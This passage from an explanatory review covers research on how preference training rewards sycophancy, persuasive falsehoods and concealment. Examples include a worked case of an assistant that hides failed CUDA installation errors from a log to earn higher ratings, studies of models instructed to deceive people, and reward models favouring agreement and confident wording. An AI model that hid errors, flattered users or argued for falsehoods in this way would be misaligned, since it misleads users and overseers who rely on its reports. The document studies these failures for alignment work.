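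Even so, the same reward model measured the gap and picked the winners, so some connection between the two was to be expected. The test mainly shows that a gap measured on staged responses also holds for another model's own responses. The researchers also found that a version of that model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the version it started from. That comparison involves only one pair of models and does not establish that the reward gap caused the difference.

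### A penalty for agreeing

Shapira and colleagues also derive a remedy. They look for a model that agrees with false beliefs no more often than the starting model did and is otherwise as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the result of ordinary RLHF. There is exactly one such model for each prompt. A developer can obtain it by subtracting a penalty λ from the score of every output that agrees with the false belief:

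λ = (1/β) × ln(average of exp(β × score) for agreeing outputs / average of exp(β × score) for correcting outputs)

If this is negative, training would not have increased agreement anyway, so the penalty is zero. If every agreeing output scores 1 and every correcting output scores 0, then λ = 1 and the penalty cancels the gap. The penalty is meant only to keep training from increasing agreement, so a starting model that endorsed the leap year mistake 40% of the time would still endorse it 40% of the time after training.

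A separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of computation and might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore suggest a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief, which would keep agreement at its starting level on average. Either version requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which is hard when an output endorses a belief only through what it includes or omits. Training might also produce outputs that agree with the user without triggering the detector.

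This part of the work is theoretical, and Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty by training a model with it. They cite Papadatos and Freedman, who earlier reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. It remains to be tested whether the smallest sufficient penalty keeps more of the benefits of preference training than a cruder one.

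The proofs also rest on idealised conditions. The RLHF formula assumes that training reaches the exact optimum on every prompt, and the results about raters' bias assume unlimited comparisons. In practice, a reward model learns from limited data and training stops short of the optimum, so the actual changes could differ from the predicted ones. The best-of-N formula is more reliable because it describes what the sampling procedure does once the scores are fixed.

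### What if some errors are enormous?

Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution but much less rare under a heavy-tailed one, where the chance of an error above a given size falls more slowly than any exponential curve as that size grows. Financial returns are a familiar example of a heavy-tailed distribution.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider what happens when someone accepts only outputs that score above a threshold and keeps raising it. Suppose the errors in the scores are independent of quality. If the errors have a light enough tail, the average quality of the accepted outputs rises without limit, provided that quality itself has no upper limit. If their tail is much heavier than that of quality, the average eventually falls back to what it would be without any selection. Almost every accepted output then passed the threshold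 because of a huge error unrelated to its quality.

The usual penalty on KL divergence from the starting model may not prevent this. Suppose one output in 10,000 is overrated by 1,000 points and the others are scored correctly. If the model learns to produce that output 1% of the time, its average score rises by almost 10 points, while the other 99% of its outputs are as good or bad as before. The KL divergence is only about 0.036, a fiftieth of that for best-of-16 sampling. If the errors were normally distributed, a similar shift would require more divergence for a much smaller gain. An error of ten standard deviations or more has a probability below 10^−23, so producing one 1% of the time would require a divergence of about 0.5 and raise the average score by only about 0.1 standard deviations.

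Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models and found little evidence of them. Scores for a chat model's text were roughly normally distributed. An automated search for text with unusually high scores found only small gains, and only in strings that a language model would almost never write. However, one test on random text was ambiguous, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts. Light-tailed scores suggest, but do not prove, that the errors in them are also light-tailed. Ratings on a fixed scale, such as one to five stars, limit how large an error can be, but a reward model's scores have no such limit.

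Light tails do not guarantee good results if the error depends on quality. In another of their examples, raters judge very good and very bad outputs exactly but misjudge those within one standard deviation of the average. Their ratings of these middling outputs are too low as often as too high, and the errors have a standard deviation of 2. Strict enough selection then picks overrated middling outputs over excellent ones, because an error can lift a middling output to a rating that hardly any output reaches on merit. The winner's quality will therefore end up no more than one standard deviation above average, however large N becomes.

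### Overoptimisation in experiments

Gao and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration that quality can fall as the score rises. Human judgements would have been too expensive in the numbers they needed, so a large "gold" reward model played the part of the raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and smaller reward models learned to predict its choices. The researchers then optimised a language model's outputs against the smaller reward models and tracked the gold score, which first rose and then fell. For best-of-N sampling it followed a simple curve:

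gold score = d × (a − b × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants estimated from the data. The score peaks at d = a/(2b). The researchers proposed the curve using values of N up to 1,000, then confirmed it up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved gold scores. A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one but did not overoptimise more.

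Normally distributed error that is independent of quality cannot explain the fall, because quality would then always rise with the score. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Kwa and colleagues likewise suspect that error and quality were not independent in this experiment.

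The gold model also defined what counted as quality, so the experiment could not capture mistakes by raters. It measured how a reward model departs from the judgements it learned to predict. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this as their main limitation and mention that people may choose options that only appear to be what they want.

Later work extended the finding but did not close that gap. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports overoptimisation in DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality, and the curve that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods. Correcting for output length did not remove the overoptimisation.

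Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. They again used a gold model, this time with 70 billion parameters, and trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they found the N, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold score. The gain at that N grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which increases by only about 40% over the whole range, a 500-fold increase in data.

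Their theory explains the slow growth by capping the gain at whichever is lower, a limit from the permitted KL divergence or a limit from the data. Once the data limit is lower, more optimisation brings no further benefit and risks making outputs worse. The divergence in best-of-N sampling grows roughly as the logarithm of N, so twice as many comparisons should support about twice as large an N.

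The pattern persisted when Aouad and colleagues added random noise that reversed about a third of the labels. Random mistakes tend to cancel out as comparisons accumulate, unlike mistakes that raters share. The experiment contained no shared mistakes because the gold model's preferences again counted as the truth.

### When is the effect small?

When raters are accurate, the highest-rated answer is only slightly overrated. If the rating error in the first example has a standard deviation of 0.25, the highest-rated of 16 answers has an average rating of 1.82 and an average true quality of 1.71. A developer can also reduce error by averaging several ratings of the same answer. If four raters make independent errors with a standard deviation of 2, the error in their average has a standard deviation of 1, which raises the true quality of the highest-rated answer from 0.79 to 1.25 on average.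 Averaging doesn't help if all four raters believe the same persuasive error.

The effect is also small if the starting model rarely produces the trait. When the trait is either present or absent, the change under RLHF is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the trait's frequency in the starting model. Shapira and colleagues conclude that there is almost no amplification on questions where the starting model is confident of the answer regardless of what the user believes.

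The rarity of persuasive errors offers less protection as optimisation pressure increases, because best-of-N sampling can make an output up to N times as frequent. Suppose persuasive errors make up 0.1% of answers instead of 5%, with correct answers making up the difference. Accuracy under best-of-N then peaks at 99.4% before falling to 98% at N = 16, 94% at N = 64 and 37% at N = 1,000.

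## What do raters miss, and how easily does a wrong answer persuade them?

The calculations so far assumed that raters score some wrong answers above correct ones. One reason might be that they never see the fault, as with the simulated robot's grasp. A language model's work can also be hidden from raters. An assistant may read web pages, run commands or change files and then report the outcome, and the user who presses thumbs up may have read only the report.

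### Judging from a partial view

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what RLHF does in this situation. In their model, the rater receives some observations, such as a log file, and forms a belief about what really happened. The belief gives a probability to each possible explanation. The rater then judges the work by the quality they expect under that belief:

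rating = sum over explanations of (probability of the explanation × true quality if it is right)

The Bradley-Terry formula turns these ratings into the probability that the rater prefers one piece of work to another. The rater wants exactly what the developer wants and weighs the possibilities consistently, so the rater's only weakness is that their beliefs may be wrong. Standard RLHF doesn't account for this weakness. Given enough comparisons, it learns how good the work looks to the rater and trains the system to produce work that looks better to them.

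The rating can be wrong in two directions. If it exceeds the true quality, the excess is the overestimation error. If it falls short, the shortfall is the underestimation error. Both can be averaged over everything a system does, and Lang and colleagues use the averages to define two kinds of bad behaviour relative to some reference system:

- A system shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation error and its average rating are both higher than the reference system's. It looks better partly because the rater is more mistaken about it.
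- A system shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation error and its average true quality are both lower than the reference system's. The rater has a fairer view of its merits, but the work itself is worse.

Lang and colleagues compare overjustification, the less familiar idea, to a doctoral student who has one hour a week with a supervisor and spends all of it describing last week's work. The supervisor ends up very well informed, but they have no time left to plan what to do next.

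Their main theorem compares the system with the highest possible ratings to the one with the highest true quality. Suppose the top-rated system does not have the highest true quality, the best system does not get the highest possible ratings, and the same events always produce the same observations. Then the top-rated system must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the best system.

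The proof is short. For any system,

average rating − average true quality = average overestimation − average underestimation

The top-rated system has a higher rating and a lower true quality than the best system, so its rating minus its true quality is larger. This difference equals overestimation error minus underestimation error, so the top-rated system must have higher overestimation error, lower underestimation error, or both. Higher overestimation error together with a higher rating is called deceptive inflation. Lower underestimation error together with lower true quality is called overjustification.

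The same result holds for DPO, which learns from the same choices. The theorem shows what goes wrong when the top-rated system and the best system differ, but not how often they differ.

### A failed installation that leaves no trace

Lang and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that installs software while the rater sees only the log. The assistant first installs graphics drivers, which always works. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running calculations on graphics cards. If it tries, it can leave any errors in the log or add a command that hides them.

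Suppose installing only the drivers is worth 1 point and a full installation is worth 11. If the assistant also tries to install CUDA and fails, the total is −4, or −5 if it hides the failure. A log with a hidden failure shows only the drivers, just as it would if the assistant had stopped after installing them. A rater who thinks these two explanations are equally likely rates that log 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, which is better than the −4 for a failure that the assistant logged openly.

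If half of all attempts succeed, the averages are as follows.

| What the assistant does | True quality | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Training on these ratings teaches the assistant to hide errors, even though logging them is better. This is deceptive inflation, because the rater overestimates the assistant's work by 1.5 points on average when errors are hidden and not at all when they are logged. It happens even though the rater is fairly suspicious. Hiding errors stops earning higher ratings only when the rater is more than five-sixths sure that a log with no errors in it is hiding a failure.

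Making raters more suspicious doesn't always solve the problem. If only one attempt in ten succeeds, the assistant should stop after the drivers, since an open attempt has an average quality of −2.5. But a rater who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure gives stopping a rating of −4.4, compared with −2.5 for the open attempt and about −2.9 for the hidden one. In this case of overjustification, training teaches the assistant to make an attempt that will probably fail, because stopping would look like a cover-up.

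A more trusting rater would not help, because no level of suspicion leads to the right behaviour in this case. Below the five-sixths threshold, training favours the hidden attempt. The hidden attempt always gets a higher average rating than stopping, because it sometimes succeeds and otherwise produces the same log as stopping.

### Allowing for what the rater missed

If raters knew exactly how often the system hid its errors, and reasoned perfectly from that, their ratings would be right on average. Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic and propose changing the learning algorithm instead of the raters. The developer specifies what the rater would believe after each set of observations, and the algorithm looks for values of true quality that would explain the rater's choices.

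In tests with simulated raters on four versions of small installation tasks, ordinary RLHF produced the wrong behaviour in all four, and the corrected method produced the best behaviour in three.

In the remaining case, the choices did not contain enough information. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the rater's choices reveal only an average value for the two. The algorithm cannot infer how much the rater would object to the suppression, and more comparisons of the same kind would not help. The researchers say that one of the three successes was luck, because the choices did not determine the answer there either.

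The developer also has to know what raters believe, which is hard in practice because beliefs differ from person to person and nobody forms a belief about everything that happens inside a computer. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the result, but only when the raters' choices would otherwise identify the true values. The alternative is to show raters more, as the white lines did for the robot hand.

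This work uses only mathematics and simulation. It shows that training can reward concealment even when raters want the right thing, but it doesn't measure how often real raters are fooled. Real raters may do worse than the simulated ones, since people also misjudge what they can see.

### Longer explanations and surer readers

For *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) recruited 301 adults in the United States through the research platform Prolific. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's full answers, usually with an explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o. The researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, and the models got between 50% and 63% of them right.

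When participants read the models' ordinary explanations, they could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, they gave the correct one the higher probability about 59% or 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the correct answer about 75% to 78% of the time. The explanations therefore failed to convey much of the information in those probabilities about which answers were correct.

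A reward model trained on choices this weakly related to correctness would score a correct answer only about 0.36 above an incorrect one. Steyvers and colleagues showed participants one answer at a time. Raters in a real preference comparison might do better, because they see two answers to the same question and can tell from the disagreement that at least one is wrong.

In a second experiment, the researchers began some answers with "I am sure", some with "I am somewhat sure" and some with "I am not sure". Each kind came with a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The researchers used these different styles for the same questions, so an answer could sound sure whether or not it was right.

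Participants had more confidence in answers with longer explanations, but were no better at telling which were correct. They ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with no explanation, a difference that could easily be chance. Length is therefore the kind of feature a model could learn to exploit.

Participants responded more sensibly to expressions of doubt, trusting an answer less when it began "I am not sure" and more when it began "I am sure". When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants estimated the models' accuracy more closely and distinguished right from wrong answers better than they had with ordinary explanations. People can use an honest signal of uncertainty, but trusting confident wording can also lead them to believe a wrong answer that sounds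 sure.

On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers after reading the model's. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model had been right in 39% of them, so their disagreement was not a reliable sign that they had found a mistake.

### Arguing for the wrong answer

A model can explain an answer without trying to persuade anyone. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model is instructed to persuade. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. One was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball.

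They then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor", usually a language model, which argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. The model's instructions allowed it to invent false information. The researchers recorded how often people adopted the advisor's answer when it contradicted their own.

The first experiment had 123 students and used GPT-4.5. The last question each student discussed was one they felt unsure about, with an average confidence of 21%. The model persuaded 82% of the students when it argued for a false answer and 76% when it argued for a true one. The difference was not statistically significant, so arguing for a true answer gave the model no detectable advantage.

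True answers did have an advantage when people started with firmer views. In the fourth experiment, which used questions that participants had answered with about 90% confidence, every kind of advisor did better when arguing for the truth. Human advisors succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones. GPT-5 succeeded 78% and 63% of the time, a difference just short of statistical significance. Pooling suitable conversations from all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that arguing for the truth raises a model's success rate by about 1 percentage point when the other person is 50% confident, and by about 17 points when they are 90% confident.

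Most of this advantage came from people who were both confident and correct, who were harder to persuade. This is of limited help because participants gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong. People also tend to consult a model about things they are unsure of.

Discussion seems to help people notice falsehoods. In the third experiment, the researchers replaced some conversations with a one-line hint that stated the assigned answer without reasons. On the first four questions, participants who never learned the correct answers accepted 81% of true answers and 48% of false ones after a conversation. With hints, they accepted 25% of true answers and 32% of false ones. Having to defend a false answer may expose its weaknesses. But the models may have argued better for answers they would have given anyway, and in this experiment those were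 usually the true ones.

### Do people learn to distrust a bad adviser?

The third experiment, with 420 students, also tested whether people learn from an assistant's record. The assistant was either right on all of the first four questions or wrong on all of them, and only some students were told the correct answer after each question. The assistant then argued against the correct answer that each student had been most confident in. Students' confidence in these answers averaged 95%. The table gives the share of students who then abandoned their correct answer.

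| Assistant's record on the first four questions | Conversation, answers revealed | Conversation, answers not revealed | Hint, answers revealed | Hint, answers not revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

Students who learned the answers became much more resistant to an assistant that had misled them. Only 21% were persuaded by it after a conversation, not significantly more than would have switched by chance. Students who didn't learn the answers were no more wary of the bad assistant than of the good one (the gap between 48% and 38% was not significant). An annotator without an answer key is in much the same position.

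The fourth experiment suggests that trust in a model starts high. Before participants had seen any track record, GPT-5 won 83% of its first disagreements, while human advisors won 50%. A good track record raised the model's success rate only slightly, but errors that participants learned about lowered it.

To find out what made the advisors persuasive, Jones and colleagues had another model classify the tactics in 3,563 conversations. Advisors succeeded more often when they used flattery or misleading statements, and less often when they appealed to authority. When an advisor flattered the participant in its opening message, the odds of success were about 2.5 times as high, after allowing for what the participant had written first. These are correlations, and the researchers say that only an experiment that randomly assigned flattery could show that it caused the success.

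These experiments show how effectively a model can mislead people in a few minutes when instructed to. Ordinary outputs come from models without that instruction, so the success rates do not estimate how often raters err in normal use.

### Believing an answer and liking it

Steyvers and colleagues measured what people believed, as did Jones and colleagues in their main results. Training uses ratings, which can differ from what people believe.

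In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, participants learned the correct answers. In the exit survey, they rated the consistently wrong assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability and the consistently right one 4.1. They also found the wrong one less likeable, yet 61% of them adopted its answer to the last question. If they had been rating the assistant as a whole, it would have scored badly while still changing their minds. When participants did not learn the correct answers, they rated the wrong assistant 3.9 for reliability and the right one 4.5, and the difference was not significant.

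Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) measured both which advice people liked and how accurate their judgments were in *It Matters How You Say It*. They asked 98 people to judge 40 factual claims as true or false. For each claim, participants could ask for advice and then revise their verdict. The researchers wrote the advice in eight styles, with five claims for each. One style stated the decisive evidence plainly. Others explained it step by step, asked probing questions, left out a crucial detail or deliberately misled the reader. Participants learned after each claim whether they had judged it correctly, and they ranked the styles at the end.

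Participants' favourite of the eight styles surrounded the evidence with related facts that drew attention away from the main point. For the claim that nitrogen was discovered in 1772, the advice said that Daniel Rutherford first "called" it noxious air that year, then described the gas's properties. One participant praised the style's "quick and uncomplicated format". Participants' accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points after they read this advice, but the gain was not statistically significant. Step-by-step explanations raised accuracy by about 22 points, which was significant, but ranked in the middle.

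A developer who chose between these styles based on people's preferences would therefore have picked one without a reliable benefit. This does not show that the preferred style persuaded people of falsehoods, because their accuracy did not fall and they may simply have enjoyed the extra facts.

People's confidence was also a poor guide to whether the advice had helped them. It rose after every style of advice, including the probing questions, which did not improve accuracy. In Steyvers and colleagues' study, longer explanations could likewise make people more confident without making them more accurate.

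Some results in the same study are more favourable to raters. Overall accuracy rose from 56% to 72% after advice. The deliberately misleading style was among the least popular with participants, who had a chance to check their judgements, and their accuracy improved slightly after they read it. Several noticed that the advice was meant to confuse them.

However, the comparison between styles is fragile. Each style appeared with only five claims, always the same five, so a style may have done well because its claims were easier. Of the 40 claims, 26 were false, so answering "false" every time would have scored 65%, better than participants did before receiving advice. Advice that merely made people more sceptical could have raised their accuracy without helping them tell true claims from false ones. Sabouri and colleagues acknowledge this and call the study exploratory.

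### Expertise, time, pay and sources

Jones and colleagues found that participants who said they knew more about physics, logic and probability were no better at resisting the advisor, although they were more accurate and more confident at the outset. A participant one standard deviation above average in enjoyment of effortful thinking was about 4 percentage points less likely to be persuaded.

This is little evidence about professionals, because most of the participants were students and only 3% of the self-ratings were "advanced". Specialists checking work in their own field may well do better, since people who were confident and correct were the hardest to persuade. But technical training doesn't guarantee accurate judgments. The student programmers in Wen and colleagues' study gave verdicts that were only moderately related to whether the programs worked.

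More time does not always help either. In Sabouri and colleagues' study, people spent about 18 seconds longer on a claim when the advice consisted of probing questions than when it stated the evidence, but they were no more accurate. This is weak evidence about time limits, because the extra time came from advice that participants found hard to use. Jones and colleagues allowed up to five minutes for each conversation, but people in the first experiment used 1.2 minutes on average, so a longer limit would have made no difference to most of them. Testing a whole program, as Wen and colleagues' raters did, takes longer, and a tight limit could make raters miss faults however hard they try.

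Jones et al. suggest that people may have been easy to persuade partly because they earned nothing for being right. Steyvers et al. and Sabouri et al. also paid participants the same amount whatever their accuracy. Since none of these studies varied the reward, they cannot show how much a bonus for correct judgements would help. A bonus might encourage people to check more carefully, but it could not give them knowledge they lack.

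Access to sources may matter more. Jones and colleagues told participants not to consult outside sources, and Steyvers and colleagues did not let theirs look up the short answers. Many raters can use a search engine, so their error rates could be lower than these experiments suggest. Sabouri and colleagues' results suggest that a good source can help. Their plainest style condensed the Wikipedia passage that settled the claim into one sentence. People judged claims fastest with this style, and their accuracy improved significantly. But the researchers had already found the right passage for them. Sabouri and colleagues point out that such a source is seldom available for new or disputed claims, which are the ones people most need help to judge.

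## Do preference data and reward models favour convincing or agreeable answers over correct ones?

If raters trust long, confident explanations whether or not they are correct, the comparisons developers collect from them should show this bias, and reward models should learn it. Researchers have mostly looked for one kind of error, agreement with a user's false belief, which is easy to recognise because the user states the belief.

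Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic search for a bias towards agreeable answers in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They first tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user disputed its answer and asked whether it was sure. The developers had trained all five partly on human feedback, so the researchers then examined whether that feedback favoured agreement.

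### What 15,000 comparisons reward

They used HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two answers. For 15,000 pairs, GPT-4 judged which answer had more of each of 23 features, such as truthfulness, an authoritative tone or agreement with the user's views. The researchers then estimated a weight w for each feature:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₂₃f₂₃)))

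Each f is 1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the difference in scores broken down into features. The fitted formula predicted 71.3% of the raters' choices on comparisons not used to fit it, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

No single feature changed the probability that raters preferred an answer by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, although an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Raters also preferred truthful answers, other things being equal. The data therefore favour both agreement and truth, which conflict when the user is wrong.

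A preference of 56% to 44% corresponds to a difference in score of about 0.24. In the exact solution to RLHF given earlier, this difference multiplies the odds of the agreeing answer by exp(β × 0.24), where a larger β means stronger optimisation pressure. The odds would rise by about 27% at β = 1 and about 11-fold at β = 10. Even a slight preference for agreement can have a large effect under strong optimisation pressure, but that pressure also multiplies the advantage of truthful answers.

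The analysis cannot fully separate agreement from truth. GPT-4 judged truthfulness by reading the conversation, without an answer key, so it could have rated a persuasive falsehood as the more truthful answer. Many answers also agree with the user because the user is right.

### Optimising against Claude 2's reward model

Sharma and colleagues then studied the effects of optimising against a reward model built partly on these data. Anthropic had trained Claude 2's reward model on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. The researchers measured how often answers praised an argument because the user liked it, shifted towards an answer the user had suggested, or repeated the user's mistake about who wrote a poem.

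The results were mixed. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers from an earlier model gave answers that shifted less towards the user's suggestions and repeated fewer mistakes about poets. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, biased praise and mistakes about poets both became more common. The starting models and prompts differed, and a reward model's effect depends on what the starting model tends to write. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training probably contributed to it.

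The researchers got clearer evidence by adding a short exchange before each conversation in the reward model's input. In it, the user asked for an accurate answer and told the assistant to ignore the user's own opinions or mistakes. Best-of-N sampling then consistently selected less sycophantic answers. These answers were already available, but without the added exchange the reward model had scored them lower than more sycophantic ones.

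### Convincing falsehoods against corrections

To compare false and true answers directly, the researchers collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They prepared three kinds of answer, which were a persuasive paragraph that agreed with the user, a paragraph that corrected the user and explained the error, and a bare correction such as "I don't think that's right."

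Claude 2's reward model scored the agreeing paragraph higher than the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. This is weak evidence that it favours false answers, because a bare correction gives the user no reasons and so is also a poor answer. The explained correction usually scored higher than the agreeing paragraph, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing paragraph still scored higher 45% of the time.

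Five crowdworkers, who were not allowed to look anything up, also compared each agreeing paragraph with the explained correction. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They were judging somebody else's mistake, and people who held the false belief themselves might have chosen differently.

This test was deliberately severe. The researchers instructed a model to deceive people subtly, then used another reward model to pick the best of 4,096 attempts at each paragraph agreeing with a misconception. They don't describe doing the same for the corrections. Ordinary preference data probably contain few falsehoods this polished. The hardest group of misconceptions is also the least clear-cut, because it consists of the statements Claude 2 rated most likely to be true. It includes "vegan diets can prevent chronic disease", which not everyone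 would call a misconception.

In a further test, Sharma and colleagues drew 4,096 answers to each prompt from the model instructed to deceive and used Claude 2's reward model to select one. This made the answers more truthful on average, but for the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected answers still agreed with the user. A scorer that always picked a truthful answer when one was available would have reduced this to about 25%. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, the reward model selected a false answer over an available truthful one.

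### Was the agreement warranted?

Raters' preference for agreement is harmless if they only like answers that agree with users who are right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a 2026 study done at Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues therefore examined what the user had claimed as well as whether the answer agreed. They used HH-RLHF, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a dataset designed to capture diverse values, in which annotators from five countries choose among four answers.

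An AI grader found the claims in each conversation, judged whether they were valid, and rated each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The agreeableness gap is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable. The grader also flagged inappropriate agreement, where an answer failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. The table's last column gives the gap for inappropriate agreement alone. All figures are in percentage points.

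| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral claims | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 | +2.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 | +2.0 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 | +0.1 |

Preferred answers were more agreeable in all three datasets, but much of the gap came from cases where agreement was warranted. Raters also tended to reject answers that wrongly challenged a valid claim. Part of the apparent preference for agreement may therefore be a reasonable dislike of false corrections.

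Invalid moral claims, which include users' one-sided accounts of disputes, are a striking exception in Chatbot Arena. Shapira and colleagues had conjectured that people who rate answers to their own questions favour agreement more than separate annotators do. The 23.4-point figure fits that conjecture, because Arena visitors ask the questions themselves. The overall gaps do not fit it, because HH-RLHF has the largest, and the datasets also differ in topics and instructions.

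The user's attitude mattered too. When Chatbot Arena users made invalid claims but seemed open to criticism, preferred answers were 3.5 points less agreeable than rejected ones. When users made valid claims but seemed closed to criticism, preferred answers were 21.8 points more agreeable.

These results depend heavily on the grader. It matched the majority human label on 92% of test items, and two other AI graders found agreeableness gaps in the same direction in every dataset. But the graders agreed only moderately about individual answers, with one flagging 42% of them as inappropriate agreement and another 31%. Random grading errors would make a real gap look smaller, so the last column may understate the problem. Three of the researchers helped create Community Alignment, the dataset with the smallest gaps.

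### How far apart are the two studies?

The studies disagree less than their headline figures suggest. Both examined HH-RLHF, where the preferred answer agreed inappropriately and the rejected one did not in 8.8% of pairs, while the reverse was true in 6.4%. The gap looks small largely because the two answers did not differ in this way in the other 85% of pairs. When exactly one answer agreed inappropriately, raters chose it about 58% of the time. The strongest features in Sharma and colleagues' analysis imply a similar rate of 56%, although the 56% is adjusted for other features and the 58% is not.

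A reward model learns from pairs in which the answers differ, so the 58% is more relevant to training than the 2.3-point gap. The 58% corresponds to a score difference of about 0.3 in favour of inappropriate agreement. The same calculation gives 55% for Chatbot Arena, a difference of about 0.2, and 50% for Community Alignment, almost no difference.

Much of the remaining disagreement arises because the studies tested different things. Sharma and colleagues measured agreement in general, then showed raters falsehoods that a model had written to deceive. Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted unwarranted agreement in answers that people had already compared. Both sets of results suggest that some preference data slightly favours answers that wrongly agree with the user, but neither supports a general preference for falsehood. This is consistent with the reward gap that Shapira and colleagues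 measured, which favoured agreement on only a minority of prompts.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on the three datasets, so their figures cannot show how much a slight preference would grow with training. They recommend checking which kinds of claims a dataset contains and reweighting it before training. Otherwise, a reward model trained on a dataset full of valid claims could learn to reward agreement in general, even if every rater had sound reasons for agreeing.

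### Agreement without human raters

Pressure to agree can also come from an AI judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched 3,602 values for ones likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers, and selected 20, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Claude Opus then wrote a grading rubric for each. The request did not mention sycophancy, but the supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that "validate their views", and the social harmony rubric rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even if the user was factually wrong. A second rubric for each value prioritised its opposite.

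The researchers used these rubrics to train Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, with GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more probable. After 1,000 steps, models trained to favour the values agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 36.9% for models trained to favour the opposites and 37.9% for training with a neutral rubric. For all 20 values, favouring the value led to more inappropriate agreement than favouring its opposite. The average gap grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps to 2.95 after 1,000.

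The researchers chose the values because they seemed likely to produce this effect, so the result shows that it can happen but not how often. When they repeated the experiment with 20 random values, the differences went in both directions.

A larger effect appeared without further training. The researchers gave 14 existing models a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before a question designed to elicit inappropriate agreement. Such agreement rose in every model, by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, and the user's own profile had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the question.

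The users and questions were synthetic, and real profiles probably contain fewer and vaguer clues about what a person wants to hear. Even so, what a deployed assistant knows about a user may contribute as much to a sycophantic answer as its preference data does. Preference training may also have affected how strongly each model responds to a profile, but this experiment cannot separate the two influences.

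### Stated confidence

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports a test of reward models on RewardBench, a collection of paired answers in which one of each pair is marked as better. The researchers added statements of confidence to the answers. Of two versions of the same answer, the one that stated higher confidence consistently received the higher reward, whether the answer was the better or the worse of its original pair. When the worse answer stated high confidence and the better one did not, the reward models favoured the worse one much more often than they did without these statements.

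Only the stated confidence changed, so differences in content cannot explain the result. The result also matches what Steyvers and colleagues found in people, who placed more trust in answers that began "I am sure". But the test does not show where the bias came from. The reward models may have learned it from raters or extrapolated badly from data that rarely included explicit confidence scores.

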